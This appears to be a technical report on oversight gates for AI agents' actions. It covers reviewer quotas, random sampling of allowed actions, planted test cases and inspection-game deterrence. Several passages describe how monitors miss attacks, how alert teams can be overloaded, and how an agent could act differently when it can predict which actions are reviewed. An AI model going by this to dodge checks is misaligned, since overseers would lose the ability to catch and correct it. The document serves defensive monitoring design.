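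Deferred checks also take reviewers' time. If a team defers 50 checks each busy day and never has a quiet day to catch up, "check later" becomes "allow and log". A gate can guard against this by counting deferred checks in the backlog.

The overflow rule also makes the gate rely more on its automatic check. Leitão and colleagues warn that a classifier trained together with a deferral rule specialises in the cases it keeps and becomes useless on those it normally hands to people, so performance drops sharply when those people are unavailable. A check tuned on clear cases would have the same weakness. Before relying on an overflow rule, the operator should test the check on the doubtful actions that usually go to a person.

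### Limits for each reviewer and risk tier

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), recommends that an organisation set a maximum sustainable workload for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. If requests exceed the limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

They also list what to monitor: the age of waiting requests, the number of approvals per hour, the time spent on each, how often requests go to a person, how often people overrule the system, and how many planted errors reviewers catch. Several of these would reveal problems before they caused harm. For example, if approvals per hour double while the catch rate for planted errors falls, reviewers are probably keeping the queue short by approving requests without reading them.

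Another proposed test separates the effect of workload from the difficulty of the cases. The organisation gives people plenty of time to judge some past cases, then adds the same kinds of case to the normal stream and compares the results. The difference shows how much reviewers miss because they are busy. An operator could use this test to estimate the miss rate *m* at different workloads and find the load at which a review stops being worthwhile.

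Reid and colleagues do not suggest any numbers for the limits, and nobody seems to have tested such limits on agents' actions. Pausing low-priority agents is still appealing because it reduces the number of requests, while a moving threshold leaves agents producing them at the same rate. Cutting requests from 19 to 15 an hour would also reduce the calculated average time to a decision from an hour to 12 minutes.

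Separate quotas for each risk tier stop a flood of minor requests from using up the time that reviewers need for production systems. But fixed quotas can leave a reviewer idle in one tier while requests pile up in another. The shadow price shows when this is happening. If the last review in the test environment saves $8 and the next one in production would save $30, the operator should move some of the reviewers' time to production. One way to get most of the protection and most of the flexibility is to reserve a minimum amount of review time for production and let any free reviewer take the most valuable request from either queue.

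Risk tiers can also send reviewers the wrong cases. Reid and colleagues propose letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and requiring human review for high-impact ones. Under the cost model, some high-impact actions are so likely to be harmful that the gate should block them without review, and others are so unlikely to be harmful that review isn't worthwhile. An operator can still use the tiers to set the loss *L* for each kind of action, then rank actions within and across tiers by the value of review.

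## Random checks on the actions the gate allows

Ranking flags by the value of review sends people to the most doubtful actions. In the worked example, the check leaves roughly 99,000 actions a day unflagged, and nobody looks at them, though on average one is harmful. The company will notice if that action destroys a database, but it may not discover a leaked customer list for months.

### Why the miss rate is invisible

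Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which cases have known outcomes. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that people then have to evaluate a decision system with data that the existing system produced. Leitão and colleagues give the example of online purchases, where a company can discover fraud only in the purchases it accepts. The company's analysts don't see a random sample either, because they get the cases where the model is least confident.

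Suppose a company's agents start using a new tool, and the check's miss rate rises from 10% to 50%. The number of harmful actions it flags falls from 9 a day to 5. The agents now look safer to the reviewers, and an operator who believes they are safer may raise the threshold.

Updating the score from reviewed actions can also make the gate more lenient over time. If a type of action scores too high, reviewers see many harmless examples and the operator lowers its score, but nobody reviews a type that scores too low, so its score stays too low.

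When the gate blocks an action without review, a mistaken high score never gets corrected. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes this problem in systems that choose which interactions to carry out, and recommends checking a sample of the rejected interactions at a known rate that doesn't depend on the score. Allowed actions are easier to judge than blocked ones, because the reviewer can look at the result instead of estimating what would have happened.

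### How much a random sample can show

The remedy for allowed actions is to review a small random sample of them. If a share *r* of allowed actions is harmful, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all harmless is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If the sample contains no harmful actions, the operator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *r* that would make such a sample less than 5% likely. For small rates, the upper limit on *r* is about 3/*n*. The table applies this limit to the 99,000 allowed actions, assuming each review takes three minutes.

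| Random checks with no harm found | Upper limit on the rate of harm | Harmful actions a day that could still get through | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 990 | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99 | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 1,500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 | 15,000 hours |

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take all 100 of the company's daily reviews for 300 days. Even then, the company would learn little about the check. If the check missed all ten harmful actions every day, a sample of 3,000 would still contain no harm about 74% of the time. With the actual check, which misses one a day, the sample would contain no harm 97% of the time. A clean sample of this size is therefore weak evidence that the check works.

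The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action. If they miss a share *m*, the upper limit becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *m*)). After 3,000 checks, the limit would be about 0.13% with the careful reviewer, who misses 20% of harmful actions, and about 0.74% with one who misses 86.4%.

Random checks are much better at finding common problems that the gate doesn't recognise. If a new version of an agent damages configuration files in 1% of its allowed actions, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one case. These checks can happen after the action has run, so they don't delay anyone's work.

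### What tax audits show about mixing the two

The US Internal Revenue Service audits people who seem likely to have underpaid their taxes. It also audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, almost line by line. The random audits help it estimate total unpaid tax, find new kinds of underpayment and train the score it uses to select people for targeted audits.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used past random audits to simulate different mixtures of targeted and random tax audits, with a budget of 600 a year. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment found $43.6 million over the whole period, but the resulting estimates of average underpayment were off by 16.4%. Choosing 10% of the audits at random cut this error to 6.1% and reduced the money found by about 5%, a difference within the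 margin of error.

Those estimates came from a model trained on both kinds of audit. An estimate from the random 10% alone, about 60 returns a year, should be right on average, but it varied too much to be useful, with a standard deviation of 37%. Nearly half of purely random audits found underpayment of at least $200. Harmful actions in the worked example are thousands of times rarer than that, so a 10% random share would reveal far less about them.

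Random checks can select some cases more often than others. Henderson and colleagues also tested a method that audits riskier tax returns more often but still gives the others some chance of selection. It corrects for the uneven selection by weighting each result in inverse proportion to its chance of being selected. A gate could check 1 in 100 irreversible actions and 1 in 10,000 others. A harmful action found among the irreversible ones would then represent about 100 harmful actions in that group, and one found among the others would represent about 10,000.

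Lykouris and Weng argue that reserving a fixed share of reviewers' time for labelling is wasteful, because it can't adapt to busy and quiet periods. Their system for social media posts has a separate queue that holds at most one post at a time, chosen because its label would improve later decisions. This is an efficient way to learn, but it doesn't provide a random sample for estimating a rate of harm. A gate can avoid much of the waste by sampling actions at a fixed rate and letting people review them in quiet hours.

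### Planted cases as a measurement

Harm is so rare among allowed actions that the operator has to plant harmful examples to measure the miss rate. These examples can also help keep reviewers attentive. To measure the miss rate, however, they have to enter the system before the gate, in the same form as an agent's real proposals, because examples added directly to the reviewers' queue test only the reviewers.

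A planted action gets through if the gate doesn't flag it or if the reviewer approves it. With a gate that misses 10% and a reviewer who misses 20%, the share stopped is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. With the same gate and the reviewer who misses 86.4%, it is only 12%. For each planted action that gets through, the operator should therefore record whether the gate or the reviewer missed it. The operator can test the gate separately by running thousands of planted actions through the software, which takes no review time.

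The planted cases also give an estimate of how many harmful actions get through. Suppose reviewers see every flag and confirm 216 real harmful actions in a month. If the gate and reviewers together stop 72% of planted actions, there were probably around 300 real harmful actions (216 / 0.72), and about 84 got through. A random sample of practical size could not provide this estimate.

This works only if the planted actions are as hard to catch as the real ones. Suppose the gate misses 10% of planted actions but 40% of real ones. With ten harmful actions a day, reviewers would confirm about five, and the operator would conclude that two got through when about five did.

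Simulated attacks can be easier to catch than real ones, as the Telenor logins showed. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how the researchers prepared the test cases.

Real examples are a better starting point. When AISI looked for cheating in its own evaluations of models, it tested its monitor on examples of cheating people had identified by hand. It still treated the number of detected attempts as a lower bound, since the monitor could have missed others. The operator of an agent's gate could adapt planted cases from past incidents, near misses and anything the random checks find. Reviewers must not be able to recognise these cases from signs such as an invented customer name that appears in all of them.

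### The inspection game

An agent that pursues its own aims might behave differently if it can predict which actions people will review, whereas an honest mistake is no more likely when nobody is checking. Game theorists study such situations with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited time tries to catch someone who has a reason to break a rule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists arms control, tax audits and fare evasion among the uses of these games.

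Suppose a violation brings a gain *G* if nobody detects it and a loss *P* if someone does. If the inspector checks with probability *q* and always recognises a violation, the expected gain from violating is

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qP*.

This is zero or less when

*q* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *P*).

A passenger who saves $3 by travelling without a ticket and loses $57 if caught gains nothing on average once inspectors check at least 5% of journeys (3/60).

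If the inspector is free to change plans, neither side can settle on a predictable choice. Constant inspection makes violations pointless, so inspection seems wasteful, but once it stops, violations become worthwhile again. Von Stengel shows that an inspector who can commit to a random schedule does better, because the other side then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. Software can easily keep this commitment, since it can draw the sample at the stated rate even after months without a violation.

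The words "as long as inspections remain" matter because the other side in von Stengel's game can count the inspections and knows when they have run out. A gate that reviewed the first 100 actions each day would have the same weakness. A gate is safer if it makes a separate random draw for each action and hides the result from the agent.

Reviewers also make mistakes, so *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes a probability λ that an inspection catches the violation. The required checking rate then becomes *G* / (λ(*G* + *P*)). For the passenger, it rises from 5% to about 6% if the inspector catches 80% of violations, and to 37% if the inspector catches 13.6%. If λ is below *G* / (*G* + *P*), even checking everything would not remove the incentive to commit the violation.

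### Whether deterrence works on an agent

Matching the passenger's 5% would take about 5,000 checks a day, far more than the company's 100 reviews. Using all 100 for random checks would cover about 0.1% of allowed actions. Even with perfect reviewers, that rate would remove the incentive to violate only if the loss from being caught were about 1,000 times the gain.

A more basic problem is that *P* may have no meaning for an agent. An employee can lose a job, but an agent may not treat being shut down or retrained as a loss, or weigh that loss against a gain as the formula requires. The operator doesn't know *G* either. Deterrence also has no effect on honest mistakes, or on an agent that has accepted a planted instruction as part of its task.

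AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automatic safeguards or human review. This can work even if the agent doesn't care about being caught, because an operator who confirms a violation can shut the agent down before it does more harm.

But random checks alone can take a long time to get that first detection. If the gate checks each harmful action with probability *q* before it runs, and the reviewer catches it with probability λ, an average of 1/(*q*λ) − 1 harmful actions run before the first catch. With the careful reviewer, that is 24 at a checking rate of 5%, 124 at 1% and about 1,250 at 0.1%. If many sessions use the same model, the operator should pause or restrict all of them after one serious catch, because the others may behave the same way.

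Random checks therefore limit harm that an agent repeats, but they offer almost no protection against a single disastrous deletion.

### Games about which alerts to investigate

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) models a security team that can investigate only some of its alerts and an attacker who can anticipate its priorities. The attacker knows the team's policy, the waiting alerts and which ones the team has investigated before, but not which ones it will choose next. The researchers repeatedly trained each side's policy against the other's until neither could easily improve.

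In one test, ordinary activity produced about 92,000 alerts per half hour, and the team could investigate only 1,000. The trained policy, which chose partly at random, did 50% better than spreading investigations evenly across the types of alert. Following the detection software's fixed priorities did worst. Part of the trained policy's advantage came from adapting to the waiting alerts, not from randomness.

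The policy was designed for a clever attacker, but it also beat the alternatives against simpler ones, who spread their effort evenly or always chose the most damaging attack. When the researchers gave the defenders a wrong estimate of the attacker's resources, the results were only about 5% worse.

One of the eight kinds of attack was left out because it raised no alerts, so no way of ranking alerts could have found it. Similarly, if people review only the actions that an agent's gate flags, they will miss any attack it allows, which is a good reason to review some of the allowed actions too.

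Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, studied staff who might look at patients' records without a good reason. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, about 1.8 million accesses to records on a typical workday set off more than 30,000 alerts. In the model, auditors choose a partly random order for the alert categories and a limit for each one. Staff know this policy before they decide whether to break the rules.

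Always starting with the most serious category did very poorly because staff could predict what the auditors would leave unchecked. A purely random order did better, and choosing the probabilities and limits to suit the possible gains worked best. For an agent's gate, this supports reviewing risky actions more often while giving every action some chance of review, rather than using a fixed cut-off below which nothing is reviewed.

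In the hospital test, the best policy deterred every potential violator when auditors had time to check less than a quarter of the alerts. But Yan and colleagues chose the gains and penalties themselves and acknowledge that the values were ad hoc. They also assume that people weigh the risk of being caught, which is more plausible for hospital staff than for an AI agent.

*Two Can Play That Game* (2018) shows that an attacker with enough resources can overload a team that inspects alerts. The operator should therefore reserve time for random checks and protect it even when many actions are flagged. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that recent models are harder to monitor from their actions alone. A miss rate measured on an older model may understate the rate for its successor, so the operator should repeat the planted tests whenever the model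 changes.

### Dividing 100 reviews a day

A random check rarely prevents much harm itself. In the worked example, an allowed action has about a 1 in 99,000 chance of causing a $10,000 loss, so reviewing it saves about 8 cents on average. Reviewing one of the flagged actions most worth checking saves about $40. Random checks are useful mainly for the information they provide, and the operator has to decide how much of it to collect.

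One reasonable split would be:

| Type of review | Reviews per day | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged actions, most valuable first | 85 | About $3,400 a day in avoided losses |
| Random allowed actions that are irreversible | 8 | In a year with no harm found, an upper limit of about 0.1% |
| Other random allowed actions | 2 | A chance to discover problems that nobody expected |
| Planted harmful actions | 5 | Each month, the reviewers' miss rate to within about 6 percentage points |

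The 15 reviews of unflagged actions reduce the savings by about $600 a day, from $4,000 to $3,400. That is substantial, but without these reviews the company would have little idea whether the other 85 were working.

Most of the random checks go to irreversible actions because there are only about 800 a day. If the upper limit on the share of harmful actions in that group is 0.1%, fewer than one a day is harmful, while the same limit across all 99,000 allowed actions would permit up to 99. These figures assume that reviewers catch every harmful action they check, so the company should adjust them using the miss rate from the planted cases.

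The two checks on other actions are too few to estimate how many of those actions are harmful. Each check represents about 49,000 actions, so finding one harmful action would be a reason to search the logs for similar ones rather than to conclude that there are thousands.

Nobody seems to have tested such a split on agents' actions, and 15 is a judgement rather than an optimum. More random and planted checks would make sense for the first few weeks after a new model, tool or type of task arrives, since the old measurements may no longer apply. If random checks rose to 30 a day, for example, a problem affecting 1% of the sampled actions would have a 95% chance of being found within ten days instead of a month.
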